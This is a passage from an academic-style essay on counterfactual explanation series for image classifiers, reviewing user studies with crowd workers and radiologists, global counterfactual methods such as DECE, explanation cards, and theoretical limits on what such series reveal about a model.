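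Patterns that people can't see are a harder case. Suppose the toy classifier also responds to a faint pixel pattern of strength h, so that its logit is 2a + b + 100h − 4. Raising h from 0 to 0.03 raises the logit of the query (1, 0) from −2 to 1 and flips the decision. If h never exceeds 0.001 in real photographs, it adds at most 0.1 to their logits. A realistic series that changes only a and b then fairly describes how the classifier treats real photographs, but not how an attacker could fool it.

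Now suppose one camera leaves the pattern at 0.03 in every photograph, and most pictures of one class come from that camera. The pattern is then part of the data manifold and can determine the classification. A realistic series should include the pattern, but viewers wouldn't see it, so a series that is faithful to the classifier would be hard to understand.

Methods that remove fine patterns do not distinguish between these two situations. ACE filters the patterns out, and DVCE suppresses them with a second classifier. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) does not use a second classifier. Its method uses heat maps to choose the region to edit, prunes the adversarial part of the original classifier's gradient, and lets a diffusion model draw the change. This avoids the influence of a second classifier, but it assumes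 that an explanation can safely leave out whatever the method prunes, which would include the camera pattern that decides the class.

In 2025, Bender and colleagues argued that a poor picture that correctly reveals the features the classifier uses is better than a realistic one that doesn't, and Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier work that also puts faithfulness first. This seems right for an audit, but a faithful picture doesn't help if the decisive change is invisible, so such a change should be measured. A simple first step is to pass real pictures through the filter or autoencoder without editing them and compare the classifier's scores before and after, as Cohen and colleagues did with X-rays. If the scores change a lot, the classifier probably uses something that the filter removes, and a series made with that filter will leave it out.

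## What people learn from seeing a series

An explanation can make people feel that they understand a classifier, help them predict what it will do, or help them notice when it is wrong. Doing one of these doesn't guarantee doing the others. Suppose a smile classifier relies mostly on hair colour, and someone watches a series in which a face breaks into a grin while its dark hair turns blond. They find the series very clear, so it would score well on a questionnaire about clarity, but they wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on the mouth. They will then expect it to recognise a smile on a dark-haired person, and they won't question a high score for an unsmiling blond one.

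### Seeing what changes

Viewers can learn from a series only if they see what changes in it. *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* tested whether people see the changes, using workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Eight workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted.

In one task, the workers saw two versions of the same face and chose the one in which the person was younger or smiling more. When the pictures came from opposite ends of the series, the majority was right for 94% of the age pairs and 89.5% of the smile pairs. When the pictures could come from anywhere in the series, these figures fell to 73% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. A single viewer would probably do worse than the majority. For example, if eight workers are each right 60% of the time and answer independently, their majority is right about 71% of the time, with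 ties split evenly. Many people may therefore see no difference between neighbouring pictures at the crossing point.

In another task, workers had to identify whether age, smile, hairstyle (bangs) or beard was changing in a series. They were right in 77% of cases, compared with 25% expected from guessing. They recognised smiles in 99% of cases, beards in 87%, age in 72% and bangs in only half. The changes to bangs were also the subtlest.

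The Google team that developed StylEx gave people a matching task. Participants watched two animations of one attribute, then had to pick the same attribute from two more. They were right in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for attributes chosen by an earlier method. A different group described the most prominent change in one to four words. For all but one of the StylEx attributes in this test, all the descriptions had a word in common. For the top attribute of the perceived-age classifier, that word was "glasses".

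Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, object that naming the attribute in a series is too simple a task to measure what users have learned about the model. They are right about the Mechanical Turk tasks, since workers could name a growing smile just as easily in pictures made without a classifier. The objection applies less to StylEx, because it selects attributes by their effect on the classifier's score. A person who can name such an attribute has probably learned something about the classifier, but the Google team didn't test whether people could use what they had learned.

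### Feeling that one understands

Singla and colleagues surveyed twelve radiology residents with at least a year in their training programme. The residents looked at six chest X-rays, of which the classifier had scored two as clearly positive for cardiomegaly, two as clearly negative and two as in between. For each X-ray, the residents first gave their own diagnosis. They then saw the classifier's decision four times: with no explanation, with a heat map, with a video of the two CycleGAN pictures, and with a video of the counterfactual series. Each time, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the AI system had made its assessment. At the end, they chose the explanation that had helped them most.

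| Explanation | Self-rated understanding | Chosen as most helpful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.14 | 5% |
| Heat map | 3.31 | 18% |
| CycleGAN video | 3.24 | 16% |
| Counterfactual series | 3.72 | 57% |

(The paper's table lists 24% as most helpful for the series, but this is the average of the four conditions. The text gives 57%, which also fits the reported statistical test much better.)

For understanding, only the difference between the series and no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.018). The series did not score significantly higher than the heat map, although residents chose it as the most helpful far more often. The condition with no explanation always came first, while the other three came in random order, so some of the increase may come from residents getting used to the X-ray and the question. The test also treated all 288 ratings as independent, although each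 resident gave 24 of them, which makes the p-value less reliable.

The residents' comments show that people can feel they understand a classifier without having learned anything about it. When shown a decision without an explanation, residents said in 23 responses that they understood it because it was correct, or because they assumed the system reasoned as they did. One wrote, "I assume the AI is just measuring the width of the heart", though nothing they had seen supported this.

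In 33 responses, people reported understanding better with the series, and some mentioned the borders of the heart. Heat maps often highlighted parts of the heart but not its border. Several residents found this puzzling because they judge heart size by its outline, so the series may well have given them relevant information that the heat map lacked. But the survey didn't ask them to predict a score, so its results can't distinguish a correct understanding from a confident guess.

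The residents also rated whether the changes in each video were related to cardiomegaly. The series scored 3.46 and CycleGAN 2.83. CycleGAN's pictures scored higher for looking like X-rays (4.55 against 4.24) and for seeming to show the same patient (4.51 against 4.14), sometimes because they hardly changed.

In 17 responses to the series, residents noticed changes unrelated to the disease, such as a shift in the density of the picture. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to use these as shortcuts. However, residents reported such changes equally often for CycleGAN, which learns to edit pictures without guidance from the classifier. The changes may therefore come from the training pictures or the generators, and the comments alone aren't enough to identify the source.

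High ratings are also weak evidence that an explanation is useful. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested several kinds of explanation on text and tabular data. Users' ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them anticipate a model's response to a changed input.

### Predicting the classifier

Researchers call a model simulatable if people can predict its output. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, in which a person estimates the model's prediction for a given input, from counterfactual simulation, in which the person changes the input to get a different prediction. After watching several smile series, for example, someone might be asked how the classifier will label a new face, or which change to that face would flip the label.

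Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *GANterfactual*, tested forward simulation with 118 people, only eight of whom had any experience in health care. Their method adds a term to CycleGAN's training that rewards pictures that change the classifier's decision. Each participant saw twelve chest X-rays and predicted whether the classifier would diagnose pneumonia. The classifier was wrong on half of them, so participants couldn't do well just by diagnosing the X-rays correctly. One group saw counterfactuals, and the other two saw heat maps from LIME or LRP, both widely used methods. A slider faded the original X-ray into the counterfactual or heat map, so the pictures in between were blends of the two images, made without using the classifier's scores.

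The counterfactual group predicted the classifier's decisions much better than the LRP and LIME groups did. The differences were 1.47 and 1.55 standard deviations, respectively, which is very large for a user study. The counterfactual group was also more satisfied with the explanations and more confident, though only in its correct predictions.

But the task gave the counterfactual group a large advantage, because the explanation belonged to the same X-ray whose diagnosis they had to predict. A counterfactual shows the opposite class. If the lungs get cloudier as the slider moves, the counterfactual must be the pneumonia version, so the classifier must have called the original healthy. Since about 95% of the counterfactuals in the full test set changed the decision, anyone who worked out this rule could answer most questions correctly without knowing what the classifier would do with another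 X-ray. The heat maps offered no such shortcut, and Mertes and colleagues had even removed the areas that counted against the decision, because people in a pilot study found them confusing.

The participants' descriptions of the classifier are better evidence. After the twelve predictions, they wrote down what they thought it used to judge lungs sick or healthy. The counterfactual group mentioned cloudiness or clarity significantly more often, while people who had seen heat maps often named organs or regions, such as the abdomen. Mertes and colleagues scored the answers by assuming that the classifier used cloudiness, since its training labels marked cloudy lungs. They didn't check this by changing the cloudiness alone.

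The groups' trust in the classifier didn't match their ability to predict its output. People who had seen LIME's heat maps predicted the output much worse than the counterfactual group, but didn't trust the classifier significantly less.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* describes a stricter test:

- Participants study explanations for one set of inputs and make predictions about another, so the explanations can't give away the answers.
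- Researchers compare their accuracy with what people achieve after seeing examples without explanations.
- The classifier is right and wrong equally often on the test inputs, so knowing the true class doesn't help.
- Participants have to answer every question, even if they feel that the explanations don't apply.

GANterfactual met the third condition but not the first two. No one seems to have published a test of this kind for counterfactual series. Researchers are still refining how to measure simulatability, but with other kinds of explanation. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) explains a bird classifier's decisions by highlighting parts of the bird, and counts a participant's response as correct if it matches the classifier's choice, even if that choice is wrong. This scoring separates knowledge of the classifier from knowledge of birds, but participants still infer each decision from an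 explanation of that same decision.

Studies with people are expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions instead. This may not measure what people would learn, because, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) points out, a language model can bypass the explanation. For example, a language model that can recognise a smile by itself can predict a good smile classifier's output without using the series.

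The bird experiment by Goyal and colleagues used new pictures without explanations, but it tested whether people could recognise the birds, not whether they could predict the classifier's output. In each session, participants learned to tell two species apart from nine training pictures. When they made a mistake, one group saw which regions the counterfactual method would swap between the two birds, another saw a heat map, and a third was told only that the answer was wrong. All three groups then classified five new pictures from memory.

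Among 26 graduate students in machine learning, accuracy was 78.8% with counterfactual feedback, 74.3% with heat maps and 71.1% without an explanation. The advantage over no explanation was significant only at a confidence level of 87%, and the advantage over heat maps at 51%, both below the usual standard of 95%. Nine people who knew nothing about machine learning scored 72.4% with counterfactuals and 61.7% without, but they gave only 225 test answers in total. These results suggest, but don't establish, that pointing to the differences helps people learn them. They concern single swaps between two photographs, so a gradual series might do better or worse.

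### Finding biases and wrong answers

The third task in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* comes closest to asking people to find a bias. The workers saw series for the gender-biased smile classifier and its unbiased counterpart, and had to say whether "smile" or "smile and gender" was changing. For the biased classifier, they chose "smile and gender" only 12.5% of the time.

The paper nevertheless reports an accuracy of 93.75%, because it counts "smile" as the correct answer for both classifiers. A worker who never noticed a change of gender would therefore score 100%. If the correct answer for the biased classifier is "smile and gender", accuracy is 12.5% on that classifier's series and 100% on the unbiased classifier's series, or about 56% overall, compared with 50% for always answering "smile".

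The workers may not have been at fault. The automated gender check had found a change in only a minority of the biased classifier's counterfactuals, so many series probably showed no visible change of gender. According to the paper, the changes were also subtle, spread over the whole face, and much easier to see next to the unbiased classifier's series for the same person. Someone checking a real classifier would have neither that comparison nor an answer option that suggests looking at gender.

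Sixt and colleagues designed a more demanding test using pictures of two imaginary animals, Peeky and Stretchy, which are built from blocks and differ in the position of their legs. In the training data, colour and block shape were also correlated with the animal, while background and posture were not. The team could change one attribute at a time and measure how the classifier responded.

The classifier was an invertible network, which can turn a feature vector back into a picture exactly, without a separate generator. To make a series, the team moved the features in the direction of the last layer's weights, much as Mirror-CFE later did. One group of participants saw a grid with one series in each row. Another saw the same number of ordinary pictures, sorted into five columns by the classifier's score. A third saw concepts (patterns the network responds to), illustrated by highlighted regions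 in example pictures. Participants then judged whether each of five attributes was relevant to the classifier.

The team registered its hypotheses and main tests in advance. It recruited 240 people online, all with academic degrees, and analysed the answers of 192 after excluding those whose written reasons suggested careless answers or serious misunderstandings. The table shows the share of correct answers for the two groups that did well.

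| Attribute | Correct answer | Counterfactual series | Sorted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leg position | Relevant | 100% | 85.9% |
| Colour | Relevant | 82.3% | 59.2% |
| Block shape | Relevant | 90.3% | 93.0% |
| Background | Irrelevant | 79.0% | 95.8% |
| Posture | Irrelevant | 71.0% | 70.4% |
| All five | – | 84.5% | 80.8% |

The overall difference was not significant (p = 0.44). People who saw concepts did far worse, with 32% correct, below the 50% expected from guessing.

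The totals were similar, but the series helped people find the colour bias, which was hard to see in a grid of different animals. It also made some of them suspect the background, whose colour changed slightly along the series, about a tenth as much as the animal's. Of the 21 people who mentioned seeing this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. They were partly right, since changing only the background flipped 2.6% of predictions, compared with 3.9% for block shape. Unlike block shape, though, the background didn't push the score in a consistent direction.

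This is strong evidence that researchers should compare a series with looking at scored pictures, which needs no generator and little work. It also suggests using both, with the sorted pictures as a check on small changes in the series. The result may not apply directly to faces or X-rays, where ordinary pictures vary in many more ways and a generator can introduce larger irrelevant changes.

Some people missed the colour bias because they expected it to hold in every picture. One participant reasoned that colour couldn't matter because both animals were sometimes blue. Showing the colour change along a series doesn't help much if viewers don't accept that a classifier can use a clue that is only sometimes present. In pilot studies, participants judged a classifier fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so finding a bias may not be enough to make people reject the classifier.

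*The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023) tested whether a series helps people catch a wrong prediction about one patient, which is a different task from finding a bias. The two readers were radiologists with 2 and 12 years of experience. The more experienced one has the same initials as a co-author of Latent Shift, the method under test, so the readers may not have been neutral. They looked at 240 positive predictions, half of them false, across six conditions. They saw each prediction twice, once with three gradient heat maps and once with a Latent Shift animation and its own heat map, and each time rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

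The animation slightly raised the radiologists' confidence in correct predictions, by 0.15 points (p = 0.01). Their confidence in false positives should have fallen, but it rose by 0.04 points, a change that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57).

The results varied by condition. For lung masses, readers' confidence rose by 0.25 when the prediction was correct and fell by 0.15 when it was false. For atelectasis, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. The classifier sometimes labeled a port, a device implanted under the skin, as a mass, and the animation revealed this by shrinking the port. These were the two best results out of six, so they need to be repeated with other readers, but they suggest that a series is most useful when the classifier's mistake involves a distinct object. When the classifier labels harmless cloudiness as disease, removing the cloudiness looks much like removing disease.

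Other kinds of explanation haven't reliably solved this problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) cites a study of 457 clinicians diagnosing acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 percentage points when they were given a biased AI system's advice along with explanations of it, and the explanations didn't help them recognise the bias. The figure combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, so it doesn't show that the explanations made matters worse.

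### Experts and novices

The evidence supports a limited use of counterfactuals for novices. Novices can usually see and name large changes. Counterfactuals gave them a better idea of what a pneumonia classifier responds to than heat maps did, and helped them find a colour bias that a grid of pictures partly hid. No one has tested whether a series helps them predict a classifier's decisions on new inputs.

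The evidence for experts comes from only fourteen people, the twelve residents and two radiologists. They found series helpful and became slightly more confident in correct predictions, but there is no good evidence that they caught more mistakes. Experts are better placed to judge whether a visible change makes medical sense. One of the two radiologists suspected from the animations that the classifier detected a collapsed lung by the chest tube that doctors use to treat it. A layperson probably wouldn't know that the tube is a treatment rather than a sign of the disease. But the residents' comments suggest that when experts agree with a classifier's answer, they readily assume it uses the same rules they do.

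Experience also gives only partial protection against bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms, some with deliberately wrong suggestions from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. A useful series would have to overcome this tendency to follow the system, and higher confidence alone could make it worse.

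Experts and novices may also need different pictures. Mertes and colleagues think their strongly altered X-rays suited laypeople, who don't know the fine details of lung images. They think experts might find these X-rays exaggerated and prefer pictures closer to the decision boundary, though they haven't tested this. Those pictures would show more precisely what change is enough to flip the decision, but the Mechanical Turk results suggest that small changes are much harder to see.

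## From single queries to an understanding of the whole model

Viewers who read every series correctly still see only how the classifier behaves along a few routes, each starting from one query. Whether enough routes add up to an understanding of the whole classifier depends partly on what counts as understanding and partly on how irregular the decision boundary is between the routes.

### What it would mean to understand a whole model

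*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) sets the strictest standard, simulatability, which requires that a person be able to contemplate the entire model at once. Someone who fully understood a model in this sense could work through every calculation from an input and the model's parameters in a reasonable time. The user studies used "simulatability" more loosely, to mean the ability to predict a model's output by any means.

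Many simple models fail the strict test. A linear classifier for colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 weights, so a person doing one multiplication per second would need about 42 hours to classify one picture. Lipton therefore denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

*2.3 Scope of Interpretability*, a section of Christoph Molnar's online textbook, similarly describes "global, holistic" interpretability as understanding how a model makes its decisions from a view of all its features and learned parts, including how the features interact. Molnar thinks this is very hard in practice, and doubts that anyone can picture even a linear model with five features. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) puts the limit for an ordinary person at a linear regression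 with two variables, or a decision tree with four end points.

Deep networks have millions of weights, so few researchers expect anyone to understand one by following its calculations. A more modest aim is to know how the classifier behaves over all inputs of interest. Counterfactual series can help only with this aim, because they record inputs and scores but not the steps in between.

### Averages and scores over many queries

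The simplest way to combine series is to average them. A researcher makes a series for each of many queries, measures how much each feature changed or how far changing it moved the score, and takes the mean across queries. Goldwasser and Hooker did this for facial attributes, and Singla and colleagues did it for heart size.

An average gives the typical effect but hides the differences between queries. With the curved logit 2a + b² − 4, a small increase in b raises the logit if b is 1 and lowers it by about the same amount if b is −1. If the queries' values of b are spread evenly around zero, the average effect of b is zero, although b matters for almost every query. Averaging the effects without their signs would show that b matters, but not that the direction of its effect depends on the query. A histogram of the signed effects would show both.

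Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces*, counted flips instead. For an attribute A and a classifier that answers yes or no, they defined two probabilities:

Necessity = P(the answer becomes no if A is removed | A is present and the answer is yes)

Sufficiency = P(the answer becomes yes if A is added | A is absent and the answer is no)

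To add or remove an attribute, they trained a small network that takes a face's latent code and the desired attributes and returns a new code. StyleGAN2 turns this code into a picture, which the classifier then scores. They applied the method to a classifier that labelled faces attractive or unattractive, using 200 generated faces and six attributes: blond hair, heavy makeup, baldness, moustache, youth and maleness. Adding makeup or youth was most often enough to turn "unattractive" into "attractive". For faces labelled attractive, adding baldness or a moustache was most likely to change the label to "unattractive".

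As a check, Alipour and colleagues explained a simple logistic regression whose weights they knew, and the scores broadly agreed with the weights. This was an easy test because the regression used attribute values from the same network that had supervised the training of the editing method, so the edits were already tailored to its inputs.

The scores depend on both the classifier and the population. For the classifier that accepts either a red object or a cyan floor, adding red to a rejected picture always makes the classifier accept it, so the sufficiency of red is 1. But if the two colours occur independently and 90% of the pictures have a cyan floor, removing red causes a rejection only 10% of the time, so the necessity of red is 0.1. In a collection where only 10% of the floors are cyan, the necessity of red for the same classifier is 0.9.

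Both scores also record only whether the decision flipped, not the crossing point. Alipour and colleagues go too far when they write that the scores and pictures give users "a holistic understanding of the black-box classifier". They chose the six attributes in advance and assumed they were independent, but makeup, blond hair and being female are correlated in CelebA. They acknowledge that their method does not separate the attributes' effects well, so part of the score for makeup may be due to perceived gender.

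### Shared changes that flip many inputs

A global counterfactual is a change, or a small set of changes, that flips the classifier's prediction for many inputs at once. This approach is still much less common than explaining one query at a time. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) assembles a library of 14 counterfactual methods, mostly for tabular data. Ten of them explain single inputs. Two are global: AReS produces rules for the whole dataset, and GLOBE-CE learns directions in which to move every input. The other two, GLANCE and T-CREx, find changes for subgroups.

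The usual measure of success is coverage, the share of inputs that at least one of the shared changes moves to another class. Two papers study classifiers of graphs (data made of points and links). *COMRECGC* (2025) fixes the number of changes and looks for the set with the highest coverage, while *GCFX* (2026) counts an input as covered only if the change is smaller than a set limit. *GALACTIC* (2026) applies the idea to groups of time series and balances the number of inputs left unexplained against the complexity of the explanation, which grows with the number of changes, how many values they alter and how large the changes are.

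For example, suppose a classifier accepts an input when a > 1 or b > 1.2. The table shows the results of applying three possible shared changes to five inputs that it rejects.

| Input (a, b) | Add 0.6 to a | Add 0.4 to b | Add 1.1 to a |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0.8, 0) | Flips | No flip | Flips |
| (0.5, 0.2) | Flips | No flip | Flips |
| (0, 0) | No flip | No flip | Flips |
| (0.1, 0.9) | No flip | Flips | Flips |
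| (−1, 1) | No flip | Flips | No flip |

The two small changes together cover four of the five inputs, and so does the large change by itself. A method that selects as few changes as possible would report only "add 1.1 to a". Its coverage would be 80%, but b would not appear in the explanation. An explanation with high coverage can therefore omit something the classifier uses. The shared change also hides how small a change would be enough for each input. For example, (0.8, 0) needs just over 0.2.

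*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) studies a stricter kind of global explanation, in which the same reason has to apply to every input in a class. A "global necessary reason" is a combination of feature values that distinguishes one class from all the others. Such a reason may not exist for a classifier like the one in the table, which accepts different inputs for different reasons.

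### Testing a rule on a subgroup

A researcher can also propose a rule for part of the data, rather than summarise all of it, and search for counterfactuals that break the rule. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020) presents an interactive program for this. The user selects a subgroup by setting ranges, such as age below 40, and the rule is that the classifier puts every input in the subgroup in the same class. DECE then lets one feature at a time take any value, keeps the others within their ranges, and searches for inputs that the classifier puts in the other class. If one of these inputs lies inside the subgroup, the rule is false, and that input's values suggest how to narrow it.

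In a scenario written to demonstrate DECE, a medical student examines a network that predicts diabetes from the records of 768 women. She suspects that it predicts no diabetes for anyone under 40 with a glucose level below 100. The rule holds for all 167 women in this subgroup, but DECE finds hypothetical patients who break it.

| Rule | Counterexamples inside the subgroup |
| --- | --- |
| Age below 40, glucose below 100 | Several, often with a high body mass index or a strong family history |
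| Also body mass index below 35 and family history score below 0.6 | Women with unusually many pregnancies |
| Also no more than 6 pregnancies | Women with a blood pressure of 0, probably missing values |
| Also blood pressure of at least 40 | None found |

The final rule applies to 86 women, or 11% of the dataset. It is more useful than 86 separate counterfactuals because it is also a claim about patients outside the dataset, and a deliberate attempt to refute it failed. The first rule also fitted every real patient in its subgroup, so checking it against the dataset alone would not have revealed its exceptions.

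But finding none does not prove that none exist, because DECE searches by following gradients and can miss a small region where the answer changes. The rule also leaves out the other 89% of the patients, and covering everyone might take dozens of rules, each with its own exceptions. Cheng and colleagues designed DECE for tables with named columns, and regarded good counterfactuals for images and text as an open research problem. Their evidence that it helps people consists of three invented scenarios and interviews with three medical students.

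### Maps of the boundary

A page has only two dimensions, so one way to picture the boundary is to draw a two-dimensional slice of the input space. A researcher chooses three inputs x₀, x₁ and x₂, scores every point x₀ + s(x₁ − x₀) + t(x₂ − x₀) on a grid of values for s and t, and colours each point by the class the classifier assigns it. The colours are correct for inputs on that plane, but the slice leaves out everything off it, and for images most points on the plane are unrealistic blends of three photographs.

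The other option is a projected map, which reduces each real input to two numbers, for example with principal component analysis, and plots all the inputs together. This shows the whole dataset but can place very different inputs on the same spot.

Suppose a classifier outputs yes when a + b + c > 2, and c ranges from 0 to 1. A slice at c = 0 shows the boundary at a + b = 2, while a slice at c = 1 shows it at a + b = 1. Each slice is accurate, but neither shows that the boundary moves with c. A map that drops c shows both classes mixed together between the two lines. A viewer might think the classifier is uncertain there, although its boundary is sharp. If a series takes c from 0 to 1 at a = b = 0.7, the sum rises from 1.4 to 2.4 and the decision flips, but the series stays at a single point on the map.

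### Two ways to misread a series

The classifier that returns yes when a > 1 or b > 1.2 also shows how a single series can mislead. From (0, 0), the shortest series raises a to 1 and never changes b, so b looks irrelevant. Yet raising b alone would also flip the decision, at a distance of 1.2 instead of 1. Making more series from nearby queries wouldn't help, because they too would change only a. A better test is to lock a and search again, and DECE lets users lock a column. It is much harder to stop a generator from changing one particular feature of a photograph.

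Now suppose another classifier outputs yes only when 1 < a < 2. A series from a = 0 to a = 3 would show the output changing to yes at 1 and back to no at 2. If the series stopped at 1.5, a reader would probably conclude that higher values of a favour a yes, and might expect an even more secure yes at 3. This is a good reason to extend a series well beyond the first crossing, although the longer series would still only show what happens for inputs on that route.

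Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe how such readings can harm someone who acts on them. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in her account, and tells her that a balance of $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. Günther and colleagues identify three assumptions that people might make in this situation:

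- Monotonicity means that going further is also fine, so a balance of $16,000 would get the loan too.
- Stability of the counterfactual means that the advice still works if other features change a little, such as her age. Formally, there is a box around the counterfactual in which every input gets a yes.
- Stability around the input means that similar applicants would get a yes by making the same change.

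None of these has to be true. Günther and colleagues plot the boundary of a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees. The boundary is so jagged that a small further step in the recommended direction brings back the refusal. The applicant can't tell from the explanation whether the bank's model has a smooth boundary or a jagged one like this.

They propose that whoever provides an explanation should also provide a card stating how far it holds. Their sample card concerns a decision tree that rejected an applicant without savings. The counterfactual is that saving 100 DM (German marks) would have reversed the decision. According to the card, any larger amount would also work, as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. A change of housing would make no difference, but a change of job might.

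For the classifier that outputs yes when 1 < a < 2, a card for the counterfactual a = 1.5 would show that the output stays yes for a between 1 and 2. Adding 1.5 would also change the output to yes for any query with a between −0.5 and 0.5. The counterfactual is therefore stable in both senses, but not monotone.

Cards are a sensible correction for loan decisions, although Günther and colleagues have not yet tested whether people understand them. Cards are harder to produce for image classifiers, because the provider can read the ranges directly from a small decision tree but not from a deep network. A box of pixel values around a photograph is also likely to contain adversarial images unless the box is tiny. A researcher could test small changes to a latent code and report how many kept the new class, but this would be an estimate rather than a guarantee.

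### Why more series don't settle the matter

A single counterfactual series can mislead. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) proves that, without assumptions about the classifier, even a thousand series aren't enough to correct the error.

The proof compares two sets of functions. The first contains every function the classifier could be, given its score for the query and what the user already knows about the classifier. The second contains only those that also fit the explanation. The explanation is informative if, on some randomly drawn inputs, the second set allows fewer combinations of scores than the first. This is a weak requirement, since ruling out a single combination is enough.

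Ordinary counterfactuals fail even this test if the user knows only that the classifier is a continuous function. A continuous function can take any chosen scores at any finite number of points. A user who has seen any finite number of queries and their counterfactuals therefore can't rule out any score for any other input.

Even a complete series, which would give the score at every point of a route, would cover only a line, and the boundary could go anywhere between the routes. In a space of two or more dimensions, a randomly drawn input almost never falls exactly on a given line.

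Mapping even a fairly regular boundary would take far too many series. Suppose realistic inputs vary in k independent directions, each divided into 10 steps. A boundary that runs right across this grid passes through roughly 10^(k−1) cells, and each series usually finds one crossing. For the simple pictures of hearts, which four numbers can describe, a thousand series would be enough. Photographs of a single class vary in 10 to 20 directions, by the estimates of Salvatore and colleagues, and would need between a billion and ten billion billion series.

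Several assumptions would make series more informative:

- **A limit on how fast the score changes.** If the logit can change by at most L per unit of distance, an input with logit z guarantees the class of everything within |z| / L.
- **A guarantee that the counterfactual is the nearest one.** Every input closer to the query must then have the query's class. From (0, 0), for example, a guaranteed nearest flip at distance 1 means that the whole circle of radius 1 gets a no. This works even for very irregular classifiers.
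- **A small model.** A decision tree of limited depth can give only a limited number of different answers, so each known answer restricts the others.
- **Monotonicity in every feature.** If raising any feature can never turn a yes into a no, one yes settles the answer for every input whose features are all at least as high.

The limit L makes a series more useful than a bare counterfactual, because a series includes the scores. In the linear example with the logit 2a + b − 4, L is √5, or about 2.24. The query's logit is −2, so every input within a distance of 0.89 is guaranteed a no. This distance shrinks to 0.45 halfway to the boundary and to zero at the crossing, so we learn the least from a series about nearby inputs where the decision flips.

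These assumptions are hard to justify for deep networks, because provable bounds on L are usually too loose and finding the nearest counterfactual is generally intractable. High accuracy can't replace them, since Gemou and colleagues found that equally accurate models can differ greatly in how often the same search flips their decisions.

One objection to the theorem is that it allows classifiers that nobody would ever train. Real networks are not arbitrary functions, and a researcher who has seen fifty similar series has some reason to expect the next to be similar. This seems right, and it is compatible with the theorem, which concerns what someone can rule out with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future research. They also accept that local explanations are useful for exploring data or debugging, where a wrong lead does little harm. But adversarial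 examples show that trained networks can change their answers very abruptly, at least away from realistic inputs, so the assumption that a network is smooth needs evidence in each case.

### What people have to remember

Even if the series covered the classifier well, people would have to remember what they learned from them. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) studied this problem in *Incremental XAI*, using a model that predicted house prices from the number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age. Their explanations were formulas that multiply each feature by a factor and add a constant, so the results apply to counterfactual series only by analogy.

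The study compared four ways to explain the model. A global explanation uses one formula for all houses, with five numbers to remember. A local explanation uses a new formula for each house, so 30 houses would take 150 numbers. A "subglobal" explanation uses one formula for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones, which makes ten numbers in all. The incremental explanation splits the houses the same way but presents the second formula as changes to the first, with as few changes as possible.

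Each of 160 online participants worked through 30 houses with one type of explanation. For each house, they estimated the model's prediction, then saw the explanation and estimated again, and finally saw the right answer. The table shows how far, on average, the formulas and the participants were from the model's predictions. Bo and colleagues report the participants' errors for the last three types together.

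| Explanation | Error of the formula | Participants' error with explanation | Participants' error without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global | $68,400 | $145,100 | $270,100 |
| Subglobal | $48,500 | $66,000 (combined) | $172,600 (combined) |
| Incremental | $53,800 | $66,000 (combined) | $172,600 (combined) |
| Local | $32,400 | $66,000 (combined) | $172,600 (combined) |

Local formulas were the most accurate, but this gave participants no clear advantage. Participants did about as well with the two-part explanations while the explanations were on the screen, and much worse with any type once they had to rely on memory. Those with the single global formula were among the fastest, but the formula was too inaccurate to be of much use. It also wasn't easier to remember, even though it had only five numbers. In a recall test at the end, participants with the global or local explanation were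 significantly further off on the constant than those with the incremental one.

Bo and colleagues conclude that the understanding people got from local explanations didn't carry over to new houses. Their results support this only in part. Over all houses, the local group did about as well as the subglobal and incremental groups when participants worked without explanations. It fell behind on the larger, less typical houses. The paper reports a gap of about $105,000 there, but the averages printed next to this figure don't match it. Participants rated all four types of explanation as about equally helpful, so they seem not to have noticed the difference.

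A collection of counterfactual series is probably harder to keep in memory than these formulas, because for each query a viewer has to remember which features changed, in what order, and where the decision flipped. The study suggests starting with the pattern that most series share and then showing the exceptions. For a smile classifier, this might mean first showing that a wider mouth raises the score, and then that it raises the score much less for people with beards. Nobody seems to have tested this approach with series. Many people would also find the task hard, since 336 of the 496 who tried to join the house price study failed its screening questions.

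### Is partial knowledge enough for an audit?

One reply is that an auditor doesn't need to understand the whole model. An auditor who suspects that a lender's classifier treats women worse than men only has to find out whether gender changes its decisions. This is a much smaller problem, because the auditor already knows which feature to change.

The reply works well when the suspicion is correct. Suppose changing only an applicant's gender turns an approval into a refusal. That one case proves that the classifier uses gender, however it behaves on other inputs, and we don't need to assume anything about smoothness.

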